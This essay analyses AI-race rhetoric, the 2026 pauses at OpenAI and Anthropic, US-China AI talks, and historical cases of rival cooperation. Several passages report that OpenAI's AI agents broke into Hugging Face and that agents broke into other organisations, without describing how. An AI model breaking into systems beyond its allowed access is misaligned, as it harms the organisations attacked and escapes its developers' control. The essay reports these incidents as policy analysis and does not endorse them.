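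Exit agreements have kept criticism private as well. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, and the company dropped the terms. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns openly. Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. Its policy now rules out non-disparagement clauses that could discourage people from "publicly raising safety concerns", and it lets people reveal that their agreement contains a non-disparagement clause.

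### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It was about the speed of the whole field, whereas in 2023 OpenAI employees had rallied around one company. Amodei gave his essay of 12 September almost the same title. The letter may also have influenced the essay's content, but that summer's security incidents had given him plenty of reasons to write it too.

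By then both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI has been rewriting the whole Preparedness Framework since August, so the clause about competitors may change.

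OpenAI was working on its most capable model yet at the time. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, said that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. Later that month it paused again, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models.

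These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition prevents a company from stopping. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop before anything went wrong, because they were short and partial and followed embarrassing incidents. The companies also had lawsuits and regulators to think about. OpenAI later wrote that the September pause had "a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure, and it was using the example to argue for rules that would bind its competitors.

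Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This is close to the race to the top that Anthropic had hoped for. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), Hassabis and Musk also supported the call, though Musk's post, "Dario is right", did not commit his company to anything. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had been working together on a safety framework for several weeks, but gave no details.

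Governments can legally agree to slow AI development, but lawyers warned that a similar agreement between competing companies could count as restricting output, which American antitrust law forbids. Amodei asked the government to consider an exemption for safety work. Lehane thought the companies didn't need one.

Other companies were less enthusiastic. Mark Zuckerberg rejected the idea that the whole industry had to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can be careful alone, but its caution doesn't help if a competitor isn't careful. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller developer, argued that the leading laboratories could use strict safety rules to keep their lead and set standards for everyone else. Both he and the laboratories have an interest in the positions they take. It would help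 to know whether a given rule applies only to the most capable models, which the leaders build first, or also imposes heavy costs on companies far behind them.

InfoCom reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China get ahead. The heads of several competing companies had found some common ground, and he answered them with an argument about a foreign rival that some of them had made for years.

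OpenAI has since asked for shared rules more insistently. In a September post, it argued that international standards could solve collective action problems, and that nobody should let AI improve itself without human involvement until doing so is safe (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common measures of progress. Altman and Brockman then issued a joint statement, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

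OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and says that developers should have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. It suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI decided to publish its own scores over time, although they are commercially sensitive. Other companies would have to test their models on the same text for the scores to be comparable.

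Altman and Brockman also write that they often make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". If so, OpenAI would struggle to confirm rigorously that a competitor had been careless, which its own clause requires. They want an industry "in which many companies can succeed", and say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. In 2015, Altman believed that nobody could stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first. He and Brockman do not say in the new statement what OpenAI would do if a competitor refused the limits.

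## Do these appeals prevent states from cooperating on AI safety?

Nobody can force the United States or China to accept limits on AI the way a government can force a company, so international limits depend on the two governments agreeing. Transformer argues that mistrust created by talk of an AI race has seriously damaged the chances of that. The record since 2024 supports a weaker claim. In 2026 Trump and Xi met in May, September and November and agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents, while Trump kept saying that whoever wins AI wins. But they have not agreed to any limits on what either country may build, and rivalry seems more likely to prevent such limits than to prevent talks or incident reporting.

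### How rivalry could get in the way

In 1950, the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, in which a state arms because it is afraid. Its neighbour can't be sure that the weapons are only for defence, so it arms too, and both end up less safe even if neither meant to attack. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the problem is worst when defensive weapons look just like offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending.

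AI fits the first of Jervis's conditions well. A model that finds security flaws can help its owner repair them or break into other people's computers. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese models dangerous on 20 November and said the best defence was "for our labs to continue at the frontier". A Chinese official who had read OpenAI's account of what Astra can do to well-protected systems could make the same argument for keeping Chinese labs at the frontier. Both officials could be sincere, and each would see what the other called defence as a threat.

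It is less clear whether AI makes attacking easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites analysts who worry that AI could find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would undermine its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. But a government that wrongly believes its deterrent is in danger may be quick to attack in a crisis.

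The same paper points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments can therefore look at the same models and disagree about who is stronger. I expect a government that can't measure its rival's strength to pay more attention to what its rival says, which is how speeches could matter. When the White House promises "global dominance", it may mean market share, as David Sacks did, but a cautious Chinese planner would prepare for the other possible meaning, a superintelligence that nobody can resist.

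There is little direct evidence that these appeals have prevented cooperation, and it is hard to find a Chinese decision that American rhetoric alone explains. China is trying to replace American chips, which Bessent gave as the reason it has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Export controls explain those efforts better than speeches do, and China had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal by 2015, before either country talked much about an AI race.

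Rivalry could also make cooperation politically risky at home, because people who talk to the enemy look weak, as Senator Bernie Sanders found after his panel with two Chinese scientists. A president with a hawkish reputation faces much less of this risk. Richard Nixon was hard to call soft when he went to Beijing in 1972 because he had built his career on anti-communism. Trump can likewise meet Xi three times in a year and call those who object stupid.

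So these appeals may make it easier for the leader who makes them to negotiate, while harming senators, scholars and junior officials. The effect could also appear later, if a future president whom opponents already considered soft on China struggled to defend the same dialogue.

### One remark in Shanghai

The best-known evidence of such harm in China is a remark Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai that the American AI Action Plan had made things harder for advocates of guardrails.

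An unnamed participant made the remark at a meeting, Sacks repeated it to a journalist, and the journalist paraphrased it in an article arguing that the race story does harm. The plan had only just come out, so the participant was probably describing a first reaction or a worry about the future rather than an argument already lost because of it. The participant was also speaking in front of American visitors, and so had some reason to blame Washington. Still, the participant presumably knew more about Chinese policy debates than most outsiders do. The account is good evidence that at least one person in those debates felt the pressure, but it doesn't show how many others did, or that any Chinese official rejected a safety measure as a result.

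China's publications since then show no retreat from safety. According to the law and policy site Just Security, China's global AI plan of July 2025 did not mention the United States or any other country, and it called for a "widely recognized safety governance framework". The plan is weak evidence, because it came out only three days after the American plan, and officials must have written most of it before then. Better evidence is the new version of the AI safety framework that Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025, which discussed the danger of people losing control of AI. According to another Just Security article, Beijing has slowly begun to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI more in key policy documents, while Washington has played down safety.

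Chinese safety advocates might have achieved more if the American plan had opened differently. Nobody can observe whether they would have, and published documents wouldn't show a proposal that an official was afraid to make.

Rivalry has more visibly affected where the United States is willing to talk. In its 2025 plan, the United States accuses China of influencing the AI rules and codes of conduct proposed by the United Nations and other international bodies. An American official who believes this has a reason to stay out of even a harmless agreement written by those bodies. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to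 govern AI. But this administration distrusts international bodies on many subjects, so rivalry with China is at most part of the reason for these positions.

### What the two governments have agreed

| Meeting | What they put in writing | What officials said | What they left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries, no joint statement | The US raised China's misuse of AI; China objected to US restrictions | Whether to meet again |
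| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in the military needs prudence | How to check; what AI may do before the decision |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Bessent wanted prompt warnings; Trump wanted no "brakes" | What an incident is; who answers; what happens next |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's call to keep AI under human control | Bessent announced an agreement on military decisions, Trump "joint guardrails" | Which decisions and which guardrails |

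The United States and China held their first official meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks the previous November. Tarun Chhabra, whom Transformer names among the officials behind the 2022 chip controls, co-led the American delegation. The US government said beforehand that those controls were not up for negotiation. Neither government announced a second round while Biden was in office.

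That July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. A dispute that has little to do with AI can therefore stop safety talks, whatever anyone says about an AI race. Taiwan also makes many of the world's advanced chips, so the dispute over Taiwan is hard to separate from the one over AI.

Biden and Xi nevertheless met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments' summaries affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest statement to come out of any of the four meetings. It was probably easy for both sides to agree to, since neither was known to want a machine making that decision. The danger isn't imaginary, though, because the Soviet Union built a partly automated system for launching a retaliatory strike, known as the "dead hand". The statement covers only the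 final decision, so a president could keep full control of it and still rely on an AI system's warning that enemy missiles are on their way.

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and agreed to establish a channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

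Some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline set up between Washington and Moscow in 1963. In 1971 the two governments also promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Such an accident is easier to recognise than an AI incident. Stan reports that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. It isn't obvious that the attack on Hugging Face would have qualified, since it was a matter between two private companies. OpenAI also took about a week to work out that its own agents were responsible, and a government can't warn anyone about an incident that its companies haven't noticed or reported.

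Cooperation also requires the other government to be willing to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

### Shenzhen and Miami

Before the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a real contribution to safety. After the meeting, he talked about military decisions instead.

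Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent said, but it is Xi's own recommendation and doesn't mention the military. In a joint written declaration with Vladimir Putin that day, Trump and Xi repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

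Bessent's two phrases also amount to very different promises. "Any military decisions" would include a single drone choosing a target, whereas "major military actions" might mean only the start of a war. Less than two months earlier, on 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, whose drones could break the first promise every day without breaking the second.

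"Involved" is also vague. American planners selected 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours that February. One officer approving all of them in that time would have had 86 seconds for each, without sleep. A real staff shares the work, but a person can be involved in a decision and still do little more than accept the machine's proposal. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations in this way. In VOA's paraphrase, he thought the governments should work out concrete cases before they had "to pay a terrible price".

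Trump's joint guardrails are even harder to judge, because neither government has said what they would require, which developers they would cover or who would enforce them. At his press conference on 20 November, Trump said only that there would be some. He had told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". His language had softened since September, when he was reluctant to add any new guardrails.

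Trump says that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami, which will start on 14 December, and that they will meet there, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The summit's formal agenda is unlikely to produce much on AI. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the agenda and saw the event largely as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

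### Why they talk while they race

Shared fear of AI incidents can only partly explain the dialogue. AI agents had broken into real organisations that summer, and no government wants to mistake a rival's runaway model for a deliberate attack. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". But *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in early May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the two governments were considering official AI talks led by Bessent. The incidents may explain why a general dialogue acquired an alert channel, but they came too late to explain why the governments were considering talks.

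Trade bargaining fits the timing better. Bessent also handles trade with China, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September AI exchanges as part of economic and trade consultations. The agreement came out alongside lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese plans to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. An AI dialogue makes a summit look more successful and requires a smaller concession than a tariff cut.

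But if AI were part of a bargain, China would presumably have wanted easier access to chips. Instead, on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips and on renting computing power abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the National Security Council and Bessent's own department, the Treasury, had directed and written the rule. Bessent was therefore negotiating safety with China while helping to restrict its AI industry, and Xi still met Trump.

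This supports a less favorable explanation, that the talks are too weak for rivalry to threaten them. A country gives up very little by agreeing to answer the phone or to keep a person somewhere in the chain of command, since neither commitment limits how powerful its models can be. When asked how the United States could agree with China to limit military AI and still win the race, Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

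I think that weakness explains most of why the talks and the rhetoric don't conflict. It doesn't explain why the governments talk at all, which could be because of fear, trade or both. A dispute over tariffs may help to show which. If the incident channel keeps working during the dispute, fear was probably a large part of the reason for talking, but it probably wasn't if the channel stops along with the Board of Trade. The best sign that the talks are becoming more than a gesture would be a written definition of an incident, with named officials on each side who must report one.

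### Neither wants to slow down

None of the four meetings addressed how fast AI should be developed. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He also says his country opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Beijing objects to describing AI development as a race, but it wants AI adopted throughout the economy as fast as possible. Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control set no limit on how quickly or how far developers may go.

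Appeals to rivalry probably do the most to prevent cooperation on slowing AI development. Trump cited China as his reason for rejecting a slowdown, even though the heads of several American developers had asked for one. He would find it hard to tell voters that second place is intolerable and then agree with Xi to slow down, although a hawkish president could perhaps do this more easily than anyone else.

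Gentler language alone wouldn't produce a limit on capabilities. Each government would still need to know that the other was not secretly training a more powerful model, and AI would still be difficult to count. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that AGI itself could help monitor arms control agreements, but that help would come too late for an agreement meant to slow the race to AGI.

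## Can appeals to rivalry or unity make AI safer?

Appeals to rivalry or unity can make AI safer in limited ways. AI companies have adopted some of each other's safety practices, and hostile governments have sometimes worked together against a danger that neither could handle alone. There is much less evidence that a shared fear of AI will persuade the United States and China to slow down together.

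### Can fear of a rival pay for protection?

A developer that expects Chinese spies has a reason to guard its model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Security meant to stop China also protects the weights from criminals and terrorists, so even an exaggerated fear of a rival could make everyone safer in this respect.

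It isn't clear how much this fear has improved security, since companies rarely publish what they spend on it, let alone why. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, described securing models against theft as "important and neglected" in its summary of a workshop in Singapore. The evidence that rivalry can make safety work easier to defend politically is slightly better. The Trump administration's plan for "Winning the Race" included some safety research, and CAISI kept testing American models after it began inspecting Chinese ones.

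Protecting a lead in AI doesn't necessarily prevent harm, though. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of *distillation* (training a model on another model's answers). China called the accusation groundless. Blocking distillation may slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but it doesn't make the original model safer.

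Rivalry can also push officials to use AI before it is reliable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that adversaries could exploit weaknesses in AI models that the United States builds into its critical infrastructure. A country could therefore become less secure even if it guards its models better.

### Competing to be safest

Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safeguard, customers and governments come to expect it, and competitors have to adopt it too.

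The best-known case is the safety framework, a document in which a developer promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as those abilities grow. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The order suggests imitation, but governments also did a lot to spread the practice. Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its 2023 summit. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, including Zhipu AI from China, the supposed enemy. Seventeen Chinese companies have also made voluntary commitments through an industry alliance, according to the state-run China Daily.

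Safeguards against biological weapons also spread quickly. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice make such a weapon. OpenAI and Google took similar steps within about three months. techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as the first time all three had released models with heightened safeguards for that reason. Their models had reached similar abilities at about the same time, so each company might have acted without the others' example.

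The clearest imitation is Sam Altman's promise in September 2026 to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, because he said what he was matching. It is still only a promise. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models. (They had tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, so the idea wasn't far-fetched.)

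A company that tightens its rules first may have to bear the cost alone. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws, according to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026). The restriction presumably cost Anthropic sales. Competitors that follow a company when it tightens its rules may also follow when it loosens them. Anthropic had loosened its own two months earlier by dropping its pledge.

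### What happened at Robbers Cave

The most famous evidence that a shared goal can reconcile enemies comes from a summer camp. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, about 11 years old, to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma for three weeks. The boys were white and middle-class, as the New Statesman notes, but Sherif saw them as reflecting unrest in the wider world, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave*.

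The staff kept the boys in two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and gave each time to bond. According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, the staff then ran a week-long tournament, during which the boys traded insults, fought and destroyed property. Finally the staff tried to make peace. Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment* reports that contact and communication worked far less well than *superordinate goals*, which both groups wanted and neither could reach alone. For example, the boys worked together to start a truck and pooled their money to see a film. Lecture slides from Goethe University Frankfurt quote Sherif's 1956 statement that such goals must be "real and compelling to all concerned".

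Later research has made the study's results harder to interpret. Perry (2014), in *The view from the boys*, draws on interviews with former campers and staff. Sherif's assistant had picked athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive. Staff manipulated scores to increase the rivalry, supplied matches for burning flags and let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared the team would otherwise go home. The psychologist Michael Billig pointed out in 1976 that the experiments involved three groups, because the staff were themselves a powerful group.

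An earlier camp, in 1953, had not gone as Sherif wanted. The boys made friends before the staff split them into teams, and they came to resent the staff. A counsellor called the winners of one game "soft" when they congratulated their opponents. Some staff pulled down a tent, hoping one team would blame the other. Sherif abandoned the study and then suppressed it, according to Australian Book Review.

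This history casts the most doubt on Sherif's claim that competition alone turns ordinary boys into enemies, but it also weakens his finding about reconciliation. By the time the boys worked together to start the truck, the tournament was over and the staff had stopped provoking them, which might have reduced the hostility anyway. Sherif had no comparison group that stopped competing without being given joint tasks.

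In the first camp, in 1949, the boys united against a common enemy, according to PsyBlog. Unlike working together to start a truck, this kind of unity redirects hostility at somebody else rather than removing it. An American politician who unites rival companies against China does much the same.

Newer experiments give some support to the idea that a common threat can bring people together. Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues reported in 2012 that drawing people's attention to global climate change lowered their support for war. In 2019, Felicitas Flade and colleagues found that a common threat made people less likely to sort others by social category. But these experiments measured individuals' attitudes and perceptions, not what governments do, and the common-humanity message that Zhang and Dafoe tested on Americans had no clear effect.

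### From a truck to a treaty

Sherif's result carries over to states only to a limited extent, because a country that secretly refuses to slow down AI may gain a great deal, whereas a boy who refuses to pull a truck gains nothing when the truck stays where it is.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) sets out five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate, and they apply to governments as well:

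- They trust each other to cooperate.
- They gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- They lose a lot if nobody does.
- They lose little if they cooperate and the others don't.
- They gain little by cheating while the others cooperate.

A warning about a shared danger mainly affects the third condition. It may not increase trust, and it doesn't reduce the benefit of cheating, so two governments can both fear AI and still race to develop it.

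Rival countries have sometimes cooperated against a disease that threatened them both, and sometimes not. In 1958, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox. It donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, an American doctor led the campaign from 1966, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Every country needed the others to succeed, since the virus could return from anywhere. But the Soviet Union was also secretly producing smallpox as a weapon, so cooperating against a danger doesn't stop a government from exploiting it. In 2020 Covid-19 threatened both America and China, but their governments spent much of the year blaming each other.

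Preventing terrorists and criminals from misusing AI is probably the closest thing to Sherif's truck. An American company's refusal to help someone attack a power grid achieves little if a Chinese model will help, and the reverse is also true. Xiao (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In the Chinese version, on the website of her research centre, Tsinghua CISS, she picks misuse as the likeliest area for early results and suggests a voluntary list of unacceptable AI cyber activities. She also cites reports that an open model from Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, helped to contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which is American-owned.

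Beyond misuse, the two countries fear somewhat different things. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese policymakers worry mainly about deepfakes of political leaders, psychological dependence on chatbots and social instability that might threaten the Party. He says they regard rapidly self-improving AI as a distant prospect, and asks why they would agree to slow down for it. But he sees limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, especially in cybersecurity. Appeals to a common danger are therefore more likely to work if they focus on cybersecurity threats than on human extinction.

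### Other ways to describe the contest

People who dislike the race metaphor have proposed several replacements, and these ask very different things of governments.

| Framing | What it asks rivals to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A joint project | Build AGI together, or agree to share its benefits | None for AGI; this is a hope |
| A space race with a treaty | Keep competing, but ban some of the worst uses | It worked for space; AI has no such treaty |
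| A race to serve the public | Compete over open institutions and the common good | Little; countries would have to accept the new scoring |
| Aviation safety | Share lessons from accidents and obey common standards | Strong for aviation, early for AI |
| Joint work on standards | Let experts draft rules that each government can use | Joint statements, mostly on narrow dangers |
| Safety as a global public good | Keep safety research apart from competition | Some influence on Chinese policy |

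Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted a framing that would encourage "collaboration and responsible progress". In slides for a 2019 talk (Future of Life Institute, 2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh listed models for a joint AGI project and a global agreement on its benefits as topics for discussion. He also asked what would be "good enough". That question is more useful, because a joint project would need the most trust just when participants had the most to gain by cheating.

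The space race is a better precedent for agreeing to ban something than for agreeing to slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the Moon landing, and kept racing. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but did not limit either country's missiles. The United States has also become less committed to the treaty's spirit. Scott quotes Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council under Trump, insisting that outer space is "not a 'global commons'".

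Chatham House (2023), a London think tank, suggests judging countries by the openness of their institutions and their ability to use AI for the common good, rather than by scale. Countries would still compete, but success would be measured differently. Martha Lane Fox, a British technology entrepreneur, prefers the example of aviation, according to Computer Weekly. Airlines compete fiercely on price but learn from each other's crashes. Regulators can also ground their planes, so friendly language alone doesn't explain the airlines' good habits.

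A narrow agreement between experts may be the most practical model. In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and a Chinese arms-control association issued a joint statement on biological risks. They asked for jointly developed standards to inform governments' decisions (NTI, 2026). They also agreed that nobody should ever create *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Chinese and American officials have not agreed to a complete ban like this on any kind of AI model. But mirror life is easier to give up, because nobody has built it and few people expect to profit from it.

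### The scientists' dialogues

Chinese and Western scientists have also issued joint warnings through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started IDAIS with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in October 2023, and it has held five meetings, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

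IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a September 2024 meeting in Venice, warns of catastrophe "for all of humanity" and asks states to treat safety as a cooperative area "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". It also calls for research into ways for states to check each other's claims, which would build trust and make cheating harder. Keeping safety apart from competition is difficult because a method that makes a model obey its owner also makes it more useful to an army.

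When they met in London in April 2026, their main warning was narrower. They asked states to recognise the "common threat" of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors, and said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls for legally agreed thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. It also appeals to self-interest by noting that the Chernobyl disaster damaged the nuclear industry everywhere. The warning is closer to what Chinese officials already fear, so it may have a better chance of success, but it covers much less of what states themselves might build.

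Exchanges like these seem to have had some effect in China. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that including senior Chinese figures in international forums and in the 2023 statement on extinction helped make AI safety a legitimate policy topic there. Yao is now among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A small group of Chinese scientists had been worried since the late 2010s, so the foreign statements probably strengthened their position more than they changed anyone's mind.

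Governments and companies have taken part in international cooperation on AI safety when the subject is research. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of 11 countries including the United States and China, attended the 2025 meeting that led to the first Singapore Consensus, according to Euronews (2025). Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates the earlier list of research problems to cover AI agents and growing misuse. Agreeing on what to study is useful but requires countries to give up almost nothing.

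Dario Amodei tried to combine unity and rivalry in his September 2026 essay. He asked the industry to slow down, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world" and wanted tighter limits on chips and distillation. According to an Arabic article in Al Bayan, Xiao said that Chinese safety experts were worried and disappointed, and that Amodei's focus on national security made cooperation harder. Amodei's warning about China thus lost him goodwill among some of the Chinese experts most interested in safety, and it didn't win over Trump, who rejected the slowdown.

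### Who speaks for humanity?

People who appeal to unity have interests too. In September 2026 China's Foreign Ministry called AI a "precious asset shared by all humanity", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). China is subject to American chip controls, which are harder to justify if AI belongs to everyone. Scholars can also gain from appeals to unity. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the leading critic of the race story, launched an international research network with Zeng Yi in 2025 (AIR Net, 2025). He may still be right despite this interest, and a chip company may be right about China despite its own.

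Speaking for everyone can also blur who is responsible. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), written at the Vatican that July, says that the world once had a chance to avoid living in permanent fear of nuclear weapons, and that "We failed". But a few governments built the bombs, and most people alive in 1945 had no say in the matter.

Unity can also hide real disagreements. If China and the United States agree to make AI "safe", Chinese regulators may take that to include censoring political topics, and participants should be free to object. A coalition can allow such dissent. The supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include trade unions, Christian leaders and progressive Democrats, and one supporter, the Project Liberty Institute, published its reservations about the details next to its signature.

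Rivals also don't have to stop thinking of themselves as rivals to cooperate. The governments that signed the Outer Space Treaty and fought smallpox together remained enemies throughout. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that only abandoning in-group and out-group thinking could turn the AI race into global cooperation, but these examples make that condition seem far too strict.

People can inflate fear of AI as well as fear of China. In 2013 Pat Barclay and Stephen Benard published experiments in which members of a group could pay to make a shared threat look worse than it was. People in privileged positions paid more to do so, which led the others to cooperate more and let the privileged keep their positions. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which the AI Now Institute reproduces, made a similar complaint about AI. It argued that talk of all-powerful machines lets a narrow group of executives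 and technologists dominate the debate and encourages countries to compete for the machines. Something like this happened in Washington, where the belief that AGI was imminent became an argument for racing China.

Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation apply here too. One protection is to make warnings specific enough to be proved wrong, as the scientists in London did. They predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain within a year some of the cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. Anyone will be able to check that prediction by April 2027.
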